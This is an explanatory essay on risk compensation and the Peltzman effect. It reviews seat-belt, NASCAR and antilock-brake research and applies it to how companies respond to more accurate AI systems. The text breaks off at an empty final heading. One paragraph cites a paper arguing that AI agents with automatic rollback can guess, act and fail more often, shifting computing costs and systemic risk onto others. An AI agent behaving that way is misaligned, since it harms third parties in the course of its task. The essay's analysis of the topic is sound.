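# Risk compensation, the Peltzman effect and trust in AI

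## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a device, rule or system has made an activity safer. For example, drivers with better tyres take bends faster and so lose part of the protection the tyres offer. Researchers have argued for decades over how much of a safety gain this behaviour offsets, and most of their evidence comes from road traffic.

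The same question arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a company's AI system gets 4% of its tasks wrong, and a new version gets only 1% wrong. Because of this improvement, the company moves the system to work where each mistake does four times as much harm. The expected harm is unchanged, because mistakes are also a quarter as frequent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on responsible AI, warns that it is easy to confuse better performance with better safety. It gives seat belts as a precedent, because people may respond to a safer machine by operating it more aggressively.

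Whether and how much companies behave like this is an empirical question. Road-safety researchers have been measuring this kind of behavior the longest, and most of their vocabulary applies here too.

### Three claims of different strength

Researchers disagreed about risk compensation before it had a name. Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938 that a driver with better brakes soon learns the shorter stopping distance and returns to the same relative safety margin as before. Smeed agreed in 1949 that there would nearly always be some tendency to do this, but saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the gain. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans (1991) quotes both in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, and most of the later debate is between these two positions.

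Risk compensation is the claim that people behave somewhat more riskily when they feel safer. It would be true even if the riskier behavior offset only a hundredth of the safety benefit.

The Peltzman effect is risk compensation that follows a safety rule or device. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that American car-safety rules led drivers to respond in ways that, by his estimate, cancelled the saving in lives. His theory treats "driving intensity" (speed, thrills, recklessness) as a good whose price is the risk of death. A seat belt lowers that price by making a crash less likely to kill, so people drive more intensely. Vrolix (2006) points out in a literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, that this theory predicts the direction of the response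 but not its size. The driver ends up at more risk than if he had kept his old habits, but may still be much safer than before he had the belt. The economist David Henderson makes the same point in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, where he argues that people buy more when a price falls, but the law of demand doesn't imply that their total spending rises. Peltzman's theory is easy to confuse with his 1975 estimate, and people who doubt the estimate often think they have refuted the theory.

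Risk homeostasis is a far stronger claim than risk compensation. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, compares the mechanism to a thermostat. People continually compare the risk they perceive with a target level. If the road feels safer than that, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. The resulting accidents then affect, after a delay, how dangerous the road seems. Opening a window changes a room's temperature for a while, but only resetting the thermostat changes it for good. On this view, better brakes and wider lanes have no lasting effect on the accident rate per hour on the road, and only measures that make people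 want to be safer will work.

The standard example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately dropped sharply, but within about a year, by Vrolix's account, accident rates were back at their earlier levels. Drivers had evidently thought the roads more dangerous than they were and had driven more carefully. The figures show that people respond to perceived danger, but not that they aim for a fixed level of it, because plain risk compensation would produce the same pattern.

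Evans has the stronger argument. If drivers held their risk constant, it should not differ much between roads or between decades. In the United States, deaths per mile were more than 800% higher on some rural main roads than on urban Interstates, and more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Converting the figures to risk per hour, Wilde's preferred unit, does not come close to removing these differences. The theory is also hard to test, because it gives no independent way to measure a person's target level of risk, so a defender can always say that the target moved.

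None of this refutes the weaker claims. Evans himself thought it beyond reasonable dispute that behavioural responses are widespread in traffic. The size of the response in a given case remains an open question.

### Reduced care, higher stakes and more exposure

People can give back a safety gain in several ways, and studies often run them together.

One form of risk compensation is reduced care, where a person does the same task with less attention. A driver checks the mirror less often, or an office worker stops reading the AI's drafts before they go out. Another is raising the intensity or the stakes. The driver goes faster, or a company gives its AI work with higher delegated stakes (the amount that would be lost if the AI got its task wrong). A third is increased exposure, where people do the risky thing more often. They drive more miles or hand over more tasks, though each mile or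 task is no riskier than before.

Exposure is the easiest of these to overlook, because a rate per mile or per task leaves it out. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of an imaginary cigarette that carries half the risk of death of an ordinary one. If smokers then smoke twice as many, the risk per cigarette has halved but the risk per smoker is unchanged. American traffic deaths followed a similar pattern for sixty years. Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, report that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18 in 1925 to around 3 in the mid-1980s. Deaths per 100,000 people were 19 in both 1925 and 1985. Dividing the second rate by the first shows that driving per person rose from roughly 1,000 miles a year to more than 6,000.

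In a polemic against compulsory safety measures, Semmens and Kresich suggest that a sense of safety encouraged some of that travel. It may have, but incomes rose and cars got cheaper over the same decades, so people would have driven much more even if roads had stayed as deadly as they were in 1925. Growth in exposure counts as compensation only to the extent that the safety improvement caused it, and we can't determine that from a long national trend. Similarly, companies give AI more work each year, but falling prices and competition also encourage this, so the increase alone doesn't establish risk compensation.

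How people respond also affects which measurements will detect the change. A company that tracks only its AI's error rate on a fixed set of test tasks, which is what reliability usually means, will miss all of these changes. Counting the errors that reach customers would detect reduced care and greater exposure, but it wouldn't distinguish large errors from small ones. To detect higher stakes, the company has to record how much damage each error did.

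*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the term "risk compensation" to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. Engineers sometimes give agents a recovery mechanism that undoes earlier steps when a later one fails. The paper argues that an agent with this mechanism can guess, act and fail more often, because the mechanism quietly undoes the failed steps. The paper bases this argument on how the systems are designed and does not measure what developers do.

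### The offset fraction

To compare tyres with AI systems one needs a measure that doesn't depend on the units. The offset fraction is the share of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour takes away:

offset fraction = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected with behaviour unchanged)

A value of 0 means that the improvement reduced harm by the full amount expected. A value of 1 means that harm did not fall at all, and a value above 1 means that it increased, which is known as backfire.

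In the opening example, the error rate falls from 4% to 1%, so harm should fall by 75% if the company keeps using the system in the same way. The actual change in harm depends on how the stakes change.

| Cost of an error on the new work | Expected harm (before = 100) | Actual reduction | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25 | 75% | 0 |
| Doubled | 50 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Four times as high | 100 | 0% | 1 |
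| Six times as high | 150 | −50% | 1.67 |

Reduced care and extra exposure affect the offset in the same way. If staff used to catch half of the old system's errors but don't check the new one, twice as many of its errors get through as would have under the old routine, and the offset is again a third. The effects of these responses also multiply. Suppose a company doubles the stakes, doubles the number of tasks and stops checking. No single change looks reckless, but together they make harm eight times what it would have been with unchanged behaviour. If the new system errs a quarter as often as the old one, harm is twice its original level and the offset is 2.33.

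If an improvement cuts harm to a fraction *r* of its old level and behaviour then multiplies it by *k*, the offset fraction is (*k* − 1) × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*), and the gain is gone once *k* reaches 1 ÷ *r*. The same change in behaviour therefore offsets a larger share of a small improvement than of a large one. Raising the stakes by a tenth offsets 90% of the benefit when an improvement reduces errors by a tenth, but only about 3% when it reduces them by three quarters.

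Evans used an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety is (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expected. Here *f* is the response of road users, so the offset fraction is −*f*. The offset can be calculated directly from one experiment he describes, by Evans and Herman in 1976. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a crossing on a private road and judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could set the drivers' car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, and they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps. The offset was therefore about 0.74, measured in seconds of margin, not crashes. In Swedish road observations from the same year, drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them but still had more grip in reserve,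 so the offset was again between 0 and 1.

Values below 0 are also possible. Fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen and make him more careful, in which case the safety benefit would be larger than engineers predicted.

The weak point of the measure is its denominator, the reduction in harm that would have occurred if behaviour had not changed. Engineers have to estimate this because nobody can observe it. If they expect a device to reduce harm by 75% when it can only achieve 50%, the formula gives an offset of one third even though nobody changed their behaviour. Accident totals alone cannot distinguish an overestimate like this from a behavioural response. Evans objected to the term "risk compensation" on related grounds, because it names a shortfall after one possible explanation of it. A persuasive study therefore needs to show that people changed their behaviour,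 not only that harm fell less than expected.

### More harm is not always a worse outcome

A large offset may not be a failure. Henderson recalls in Econlib that, at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, he objected that being able to drive more intensely is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. Peltzman had asked whether the rules achieved their stated goal of fewer deaths, and had not added up their costs and benefits.

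The AI example can be worked through in dollars, using invented figures. A company uses its system to handle refund requests. Each request saves $10 of staff time and each mistake costs $100, so at a 4% error rate the company loses an average of $4 per request to mistakes and gains $6 overall. The new version, with a 1% error rate, would gain $9 per request on the same work. But the company uses it for supplier contracts instead, which save $60 each and cost $400 when they go wrong. The average loss is again $4, so the offset fraction is 1, but the company now gains $56 per contract. If a mistake cost $600, the expected harm per task would be 50% higher than with the old version, and the company would still gain $54. Judged by harm alone, this would be backfire, but the company would be right to carry on.

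Nor does compensating have to be a sign of recklessness. In the model that Hause (2006) sets out in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, stronger risk aversion makes the offset larger relative to the direct effect of the policy. (He also derives the conditions for backfire.)

This defence assumes that whoever enjoys the benefit also bears the harm. If suppliers bear the cost of mistakes in those contracts, the company has no reason to hold back, and it would automate a contract that saves it $2 and costs a supplier $4 on average. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* finds the same split for agents that can undo their own steps: the developer gets speed and convenience, while others pay for the computing and bear the systemic risk of constant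 reversals. For product safety rules, *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) notes that many empirical analyses find rising harm to third parties, while others find compensating behaviour without any such rise.

The defence also fails when people misjudge the risk. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that separates objective safety from the safety people feel, with danger arising when people feel safer than they are. Painted pedestrian crossings may be an example. A five-year study by Herms, published in 1972, compared 400 marked crossings with 400 unmarked ones. Cars hit 177 pedestrians on the marked crossings and 31 on the unmarked ones. Much of the gap reflects heavier use of the marked crossings, but cars still hit about twice as many pedestrians there relative to the number crossing. Evans concluded that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers'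 behaviour did not justify. Pedestrians who thought a painted line would stop a car were not knowingly trading safety for convenience. The true effect of the paint is smaller than a doubling if cities tended to paint crossings that were already more dangerous.

Evans doubted that drivers do much weighing of pros and cons. He could not picture a drunk driver deciding to speed up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. A company planning its use of AI has more time to think, but its risk is harder to estimate because the 1% error rate comes from the old tasks. If the system gets 3% of the contracts wrong, the average loss is $12, not $4, and the company may learn this only after it has handed over many of them.

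### Hedlund's four conditions

Given that people compensate for some safety measures and ignore others, it would help to know in advance which is which. James Hedlund, who reviewed the field in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists in 2000, wrote of people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarises with his rules of thumb:

- The person notices the measure. A safety change that is hard to notice is unlikely to draw a response.
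- The measure affects the person, by making the task physically easier, by changing attitudes or by making it feel less dangerous.
- The person has a motive to change behaviour, such as saving time or getting more done.
- The person is free to change. Driving leaves a lot of latitude because the police enforce most traffic laws loosely, whereas tight control of behaviour leaves little room to compensate.

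Hedlund called this a compensation index, though it works more like a checklist. The condition that people notice the safety measure has the firmest support. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users, such as a reinforcing beam inside a car door, that had produced a measurable response. He also found little sign that drivers respond to devices that only make a crash more survivable, even conspicuous ones, but much more sign that they respond to devices that change how the car handles. One likely reason is that drivers get feedback from better brakes every day but may never learn what an airbag does.

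An AI system's error rate can be hard to judge from experience. Someone who checks twenty results has a 44% chance of finding no mistakes if the system's error rate is 4%, and an 82% chance if it is 1%. Many users could not tell the two systems apart this way and would have to rely on published test scores or what colleagues say. But a user who handles hundreds of results a week and has to repair the bad ones will soon notice the difference.

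The conditions describe a single driver who notices the new brakes, wants to get home and has a foot on the pedal. In an organization, different people may fill these roles. A programmer may notice that the system has improved, while a manager wants to save money and a compliance department has the power to change the procedure. Compensation then depends on these people passing on what they know, which can slow it down. The people who decide to use the system where errors matter more may also never have seen it make a mistake.

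## Seat belts and crash protection, on the road and on the racetrack

Economists took almost thirty years to get a reasonably clear answer about seat belts, which should be an easy case because the person who notices the protection also decides how fast to go. Their early estimates of the offset fraction ranged from about 0 to 1. They disagreed mostly about how many people would have died without the belts.

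### Peltzman's 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began requiring safety features in new cars. According to Econlib, these included a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to break through, a steering column that absorbed energy in a crash, and a seat belt for everyone in the car. Apart from the brakes, these features make crashes easier to survive without preventing them.

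Peltzman began with the engineering literature on how many lives such devices could save. He then needed to estimate what the country's death rate would have been without them. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with the Chicago Booth business school, he recalls giving this job to a research assistant. The assistant used statistics on how road deaths had moved with economic and other conditions to forecast the death rate, then compared the forecast with the actual rate. If the rules had worked as the engineers hoped, the actual rate would have been well below the forecast, but the assistant couldn't find any benefit.

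Peltzman concluded that the rules had led to more accidents, but that these were less harmful on average. Fewer people died inside cars, while more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. This pattern is more informative than the total number of deaths. If engineers had overestimated the new equipment, deaths inside cars would have fallen less than expected, but that would not explain why more pedestrians died. More frequent crashes would explain it, because the belts and padding would protect people inside cars from some of the extra danger but would not protect people outside.

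The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with the finding Peltzman said he could state most confidently: "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." His estimate of the offset fraction was therefore about 1.

The estimated offset depends on the forecast of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers expected the rules to cut deaths by 20%, and that 50,000 people died in a year with the rules in force. If the forecast without the rules is also 50,000, the estimated offset is 1. But if 55,600 people would actually have died without them, the rules cut deaths by about 10% and the true offset is about a half. A forecast that is 10% too low can therefore make a partial offset look complete.

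A graph of death rates can't settle the question either. Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety site, notes that American deaths per registered vehicle show no drop in response to the 1966 act that brought in the standards. A sudden drop was unlikely because the standards applied only to new vehicles, and most people kept driving old ones. Any benefit would have appeared over many years, while the death rate was also changing for other reasons.

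### The critics and the re-estimates

H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), which was published with a reply by Peltzman. Joksch found the equations too unstable to use for prediction, as Peltzman had done. He thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. He also found that Peltzman's comparisons across years and across places disagreed on important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident record.

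Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also rejected Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour. As Robertson read it, drivers go faster in safer cars to have more time to earn money, and he found no empirical support for this. He pointed to evidence that Peltzman had not considered, and to several researchers who had found that belts and the new car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes.

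That last point is weaker than it looks, because Peltzman agreed that the new cars protected people in a crash but claimed that there were more crashes. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, make the general objection that a researcher who studies only crashes has no data on the journeys that ended safely, and so cannot tell whether a device changed the chance of crashing. Joksch's criticism is stronger, because if the forecast is unreliable, so is the estimate of zero lives saved, whether or not the theory is right.

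In the Booth interview, Peltzman says his critics don't dispute the basic theory of an offsetting response, only its size in particular cases. This is true of most later economists, though not of Robertson.

Those economists mostly kept Peltzman's approach and tried to improve the data or the equations. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting in national figures over time, but it appeared to be much smaller than the engineering benefits. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper's *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (1992), however, found an offset large enough to matter, though the estimate was imprecise. They expected compulsory restraints combined with higher speed limits to have only a modest net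 effect on deaths.

Chirinko and Harper also found that the answer depended heavily on the mathematical form of the equation, which is probably the main lesson of this round of work. The national death rate provides only one data point a year and dozens of things influence it, so several reasonable equations fit it about equally well but imply quite different offsets.

Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, used data from 2,627 American counties in both 1970 and 1980 to test whether counties had fewer deaths where regulation had made cars safer. None of the effects of safety-device regulation was statistically significant, which he took as some support for an offset. The support would be stronger if the estimates had been precise, because an insignificant result may mean either that drivers cancelled the benefit or that the data were too noisy to reveal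 it.

### Watching the drivers

Researchers can avoid relying on the forecast by watching how people drive before and after they start wearing belts. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after it made belts compulsory, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, who were not subject to the law. Belt use rose from 16% of drivers to 77% in Newfoundland and did not change in Nova Scotia.

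Lund and Zador measured drivers' speed, their distance from the car in front, the gaps they accepted when turning, and their response to a yellow light. The comparison with Nova Scotia helps account for weather, petrol prices or changes in cars, which might have altered driving in both provinces. The only difference they found was that Newfoundland drivers became slower relative to Nova Scotians on four-lane expressways, which is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. They concluded that the hypothesis had no merit as an explanation of what happens to deaths and injuries after seat belt laws.

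This is a fairly demanding test because about three in five drivers had newly started wearing a belt. If each of them had driven 5 km/h faster, average speed would have risen by 3 km/h, which should be detectable in a large enough set of roadside measurements.

Still, roadside observers see only some of the ways people can take more risk. They can't tell whether a driver is daydreaming, or whether someone out in a snowstorm would once have stayed at home (an example Maheshri and Winston give of how belts might increase risk). Newfoundland drivers did not drive faster or follow more closely, which is what most people mean by the Peltzman effect, but they may have compensated in ways the observers couldn't see.

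### Using belt laws to isolate the effect of belts

Any extra risk that roadside observers miss should still show up in the deaths of people outside the car. Seat belts don't protect these people, so if their deaths rise with belt use, careless driving is a likely reason. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) applied this test to all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died each year.

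The effect of seat belts on deaths is hard to measure because people choose whether to wear them. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, and a state with rising deaths may campaign for belt use. Belt use and deaths can then rise together even though belts save lives. Cohen and Einav suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken this pattern for risk compensation.

To solve this, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had caused. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next decade or so. The timing depended largely on politics and had little to do with whether the roads were getting more dangerous. It mattered, for example, whether the governor wanted to spend the session on gun control or the budget, and how strongly legislators felt about individual rights. A jump in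 belt use caused by a new law was therefore close to an experiment. Economists call a variable used the way the laws were used here an instrument. Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each kind of law raised belt use, then how deaths changed with the part of belt use that the laws explained.

Changing the method reverses the results. The table shows the estimated change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%.

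| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Only changes in belt use due to laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

In the last row, belts clearly save occupants, and their effect on people outside the car is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first row shows more pedestrian deaths, which would support Peltzman, but taken at face value it would also mean that belts kill the people who wear them. Nobody believes that, so the comparison in the first row must be flawed.

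The estimate is also imprecise. A 10% rise in belt use might have changed deaths outside cars by anything from a fall of nearly 3% to an increase of 2%, using the usual 95% range. Cohen and Einav therefore did not rule out compensation. A 2% increase would mean about 100 extra deaths a year outside cars, while on their central estimate the same rise in belt use saves about 465 people inside. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, the harm to others would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved.

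The instrument also has weaknesses. A state might launch a general safety campaign alongside its belt law, which would make drivers more careful and hide some risk compensation. Cohen and Einav had no formal test for this, but they checked whether rising deaths had prompted states to pass laws sooner and found no sign of it.

One of Cohen and Einav's results doesn't fit. Some states had primary enforcement, which let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt. Others had secondary enforcement, which allowed a fine only if police had stopped the driver for something else. When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, leaving out belt use, adopting a primary law was associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars in one version of the equation, but the increase disappeared in another. They thought something other than belts was responsible, but could not say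 what.

### Two more decades of belt laws

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) is the strongest later test. It reproduces Cohen and Einav's results, then adds the years from 1998 to 2019, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. It also uses a newer statistical method, because the standard one can give wrong estimates when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time.

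Primary laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%. In the main models, deaths outside cars did not change detectably under any type of law. Anderson and colleagues also followed states year by year before and after they adopted a primary law. Before adoption, deaths moved much as they did elsewhere. Afterwards, deaths inside cars dropped and stayed down, while deaths outside cars, if anything, fell slightly. The later years showed no sign of a slow response in which drivers gradually learned to rely on their belts.

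Cohen and Einav's puzzling rise in deaths outside cars under primary laws still appears in the data up to 1997, but becomes statistically insignificant with the extra 22 years. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, upgrading from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four specifications. One other specification shows an increase under secondary laws. These increases could suggest a Peltzman effect, but if belts were the cause, these deaths should rise more in states that adopt primary enforcement from the start, where belt use rises by about 22 percentage points, than in states that upgrade, where it rises by about 13.

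### Why belt laws save fewer lives than crash tests suggest

Maheshri and Winston also note that crash tests and studies of crash reports generally put the reduction in deaths from seat belts at 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states put it at around 10% or less. They attribute the difference to methods that look only at crashes and ignore drivers' behaviour. If they are right, compensation affects deaths among people inside the car, and a count of pedestrian deaths would not reveal it.

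Much of the contrast is arithmetic, however, because a law can only help people who start wearing a belt because of it. In Cohen and Einav's data, average belt use was about 31% just before a state's law, and the law added about 11 percentage points with secondary enforcement and 22 with primary. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45% and everyone is equally likely to crash, deaths inside cars should fall by about 6% under a secondary law and 11% under a primary one. Cohen and Einav's figures were 4% and 5.9%.

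That leaves a shortfall of roughly a third for secondary laws and a half for primary laws. With the 9% at the top of Anderson and colleagues' range, the shortfall for primary laws is only about a fifth. Compensation might explain some of it, for instance if belted drivers ran off the road more often where there was nobody else to hit. A simpler explanation is that cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and the reckless drivers who crash most often are the last to comply. The law therefore saves fewer lives than the crash tests imply, even if nobody drives differently.

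Cohen and Einav also looked at the number of accidents in 17 states over six years and found no significant change with belt use. Police records of minor accidents are patchy, so this is only modest evidence, but it agrees with the data on pedestrian deaths and the Newfoundland observations.

### Racing drivers

If risk compensation is weak on the road because the motive is weak, it should be stronger on a racetrack. Racing drivers gain places and prize money by going faster, while ordinary drivers save a few minutes. Racing drivers also know a great deal about what happens in a crash, whereas many ordinary drivers may not think about their belts after the first week.

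Racing data also avoid many of the problems with road data. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organization. They could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer, Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Every driver in a NASCAR race also wears a safety harness.

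Sobel and Nesbit used races from 1972 to 1993. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they found about 2% more reckless driving for a 10% improvement in the safety of the cars. If this means 2% more accidents, each 10% less likely to injure, then injuries fall by about 8% and the offset fraction is a little under 0.2. Sobel and Nesbit concluded that the extra recklessness was real but too small to raise the number of injuries, despite the word "backfires" in the headline. To check that newcomers were not responsible for the result, they also followed five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, and found that these drivers also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

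A later estimate by Andrew Maness is higher. He analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). By the same calculation, the offset would be about a third. The difference may come partly from the sport's rules, since the period Maness studied includes the Chase, a championship playoff that, according to Building Speed, encouraged drivers to take more risks.

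Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) compared NASCAR races before and after a 2001 rule that made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, which stops the head from whipping forward when the belts catch the body. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased. Drivers kept nearly all of the safety benefit, while spectators and pit crews faced more risk, much as Peltzman had argued about pedestrians.

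It is hard to credit the restraint alone with these changes. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* records that tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002, and drivers' seats also improved. This makes the restraint's own effect hard to estimate, but it is less of a problem for the general argument about risk compensation, since softer walls also give drivers a reason to take chances. A bigger limitation is that there is evidence of a higher risk to pit crews but no count of injured mechanics, which is needed to calculate the offset for everyone at the track.

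The only estimate from racing that is close to Peltzman's comes from Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, studied the years from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes had, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged, which is an offset of about 1. This is limited evidence because it covers one decade of one sport, with so few drivers that a handful of accidents can change the result.

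Potter also found that racing drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying if they crashed. This is surprising, because ordinary drivers seem to respond little to better crash protection. A likely reason is that racing drivers often see colleagues walk away from wrecks. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported 3,000 crashes but no deaths in competition in the five years after the NASCAR driver Dale Earnhardt was killed at Daytona in 2001.

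### Motive and competition

Racing meets Hedlund's conditions for compensation about as fully as any activity could, yet in the NASCAR estimates, compensation offsets only between about a fifth and a third of the safety gain. Drivers with a strong motive to compensate evidently do so enough for researchers to measure, which has been difficult on the road, but not necessarily enough to cancel the gain. Even with better crash protection, racing drivers have a reason to avoid crashing, because they lose the race if they wreck the car.

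Racing drivers face a competitive pressure that commuters do not. If one driver keeps all the extra safety and races exactly as before, the others take the tighter gaps and the cautious driver drops down the order. Even a driver who was content with the old balance of speed and danger therefore has to take more risk to keep their place. Once everyone takes the tighter gaps, drivers have gained no places on average. A commuter who drives faster gets home earlier, but much of what racing drivers gain from extra risk comes at one another's expense. The same would be true of AI firms competing to be first.

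Race organizers may not mind more accidents. *The demand for aggressive behavior in American stock car racing* (2011) relates the size of NASCAR's television audience to how aggressively the drivers race, and finds that aggression is a very important part of what viewers want. Sobel and Nesbit had similarly argued that fans who like crashes but don't want anyone hurt are better off with safer cars and more accidents. A regulator who wants fewer crashes can't assume that a sport or industry whose income depends on taking risks will want that too.

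### What Peltzman did and did not claim

In the Booth interview, Peltzman calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he still holds the idea behind it. He argues that regulation stops people from doing something they would otherwise choose but doesn't remove their reasons for choosing it, so some offsetting behaviour will follow any regulation. He never told anyone not to wear a seat belt, and he considers it ridiculous that people thought he opposed them.

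This position is more modest than the one Peltzman took in 1975. The result he was most confident about then, that the rules had not changed the death rate, has held up worst. His general theory has held up better, mainly because of evidence from racing drivers, but the evidence still doesn't support applying it to "any regulation". Lund and Zador studied drivers in a province as they began wearing seat belts and found no offsetting behaviour.

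## Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes change how a car handles, while a seat belt has no effect until the car crashes. Antilock brakes are therefore a better test of Gibson and Crooks's prediction that drivers will use up the extra safety margin that better brakes give them.

In an emergency, drivers often brake so hard that the wheels lock, meaning they stop turning while the car slides on. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer and the car goes straight ahead. If the rear wheels lock, the car may spin. An antilock system detects that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second for as long as the driver keeps pressing the pedal. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, describes tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety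 agency, in which the system was very good at keeping cars steerable and preventing spins. It shortened stopping distances substantially on wet roads and slightly on dry ones, but lengthened them considerably on gravel.

Drivers can tell when antilock brakes are working because the pedal vibrates and the mechanism makes a noise. They may also notice that the car stays straight when they brake hard in the rain. An airbag gives no such feedback, so by Hedlund's conditions drivers should compensate more for antilock brakes than for airbags.

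### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

The best experiment on antilock brakes took place in Munich in the early 1980s, when few cars had them. German researchers wanted to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, under which the brakes should not reduce accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment made it unlikely that any difference between the groups arose because a certain kind of person chooses a car with better brakes.

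*Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) found that the two groups crashed at about the same overall rate but had different types of crash. This was disappointing because a study of past German crashes had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car could prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. However, the crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than the ones they prevented, so Evans thinks the brakes probably reduced harm overall. The offset fraction was therefore about 1 for the number of crashes, but probably lower for harm.

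The crash totals could have been equal even if the drivers hadn't changed their behaviour, because a car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit from behind by one that can't. Evans, who worked for General Motors, measured this effect using seven of the company's models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. In crash records from five American states, the newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the car in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second figure is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Some of the new crashes in Munich may have happened in the same way.

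In 1985 and 1986 the Munich researchers also collected data on how the taxis accelerated and on the drivers' behaviour and attitudes, and they identified six mechanisms of compensation. Two of these were that drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and that they overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions. The driving data are from at least two years after the accident data, so they can't show which of the mechanisms, if any, caused the crashes in the first period.

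Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, tested whether drivers compensate more for a device that prevents crashes than for one that prevents injuries. They filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and matched the films to questionnaires the drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at a significantly shorter interval, which uses up some of the extra braking margin. They went no faster, perhaps because the traffic was too heavy for drivers to choose their speed. Sagberg and colleagues concluded that drivers compensated more for antilock brakes than for airbags.

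Drivers with antilock brakes were also less likely to wear a seat belt. This could be further compensation, but when the researchers took several factors into account together, they found that the drivers' backgrounds or other features of their cars might explain the difference. The difference in following distance was more robust. The Oslo drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so this evidence is weaker than it would have been with Munich's design.

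### Speed checks and borrowed cars

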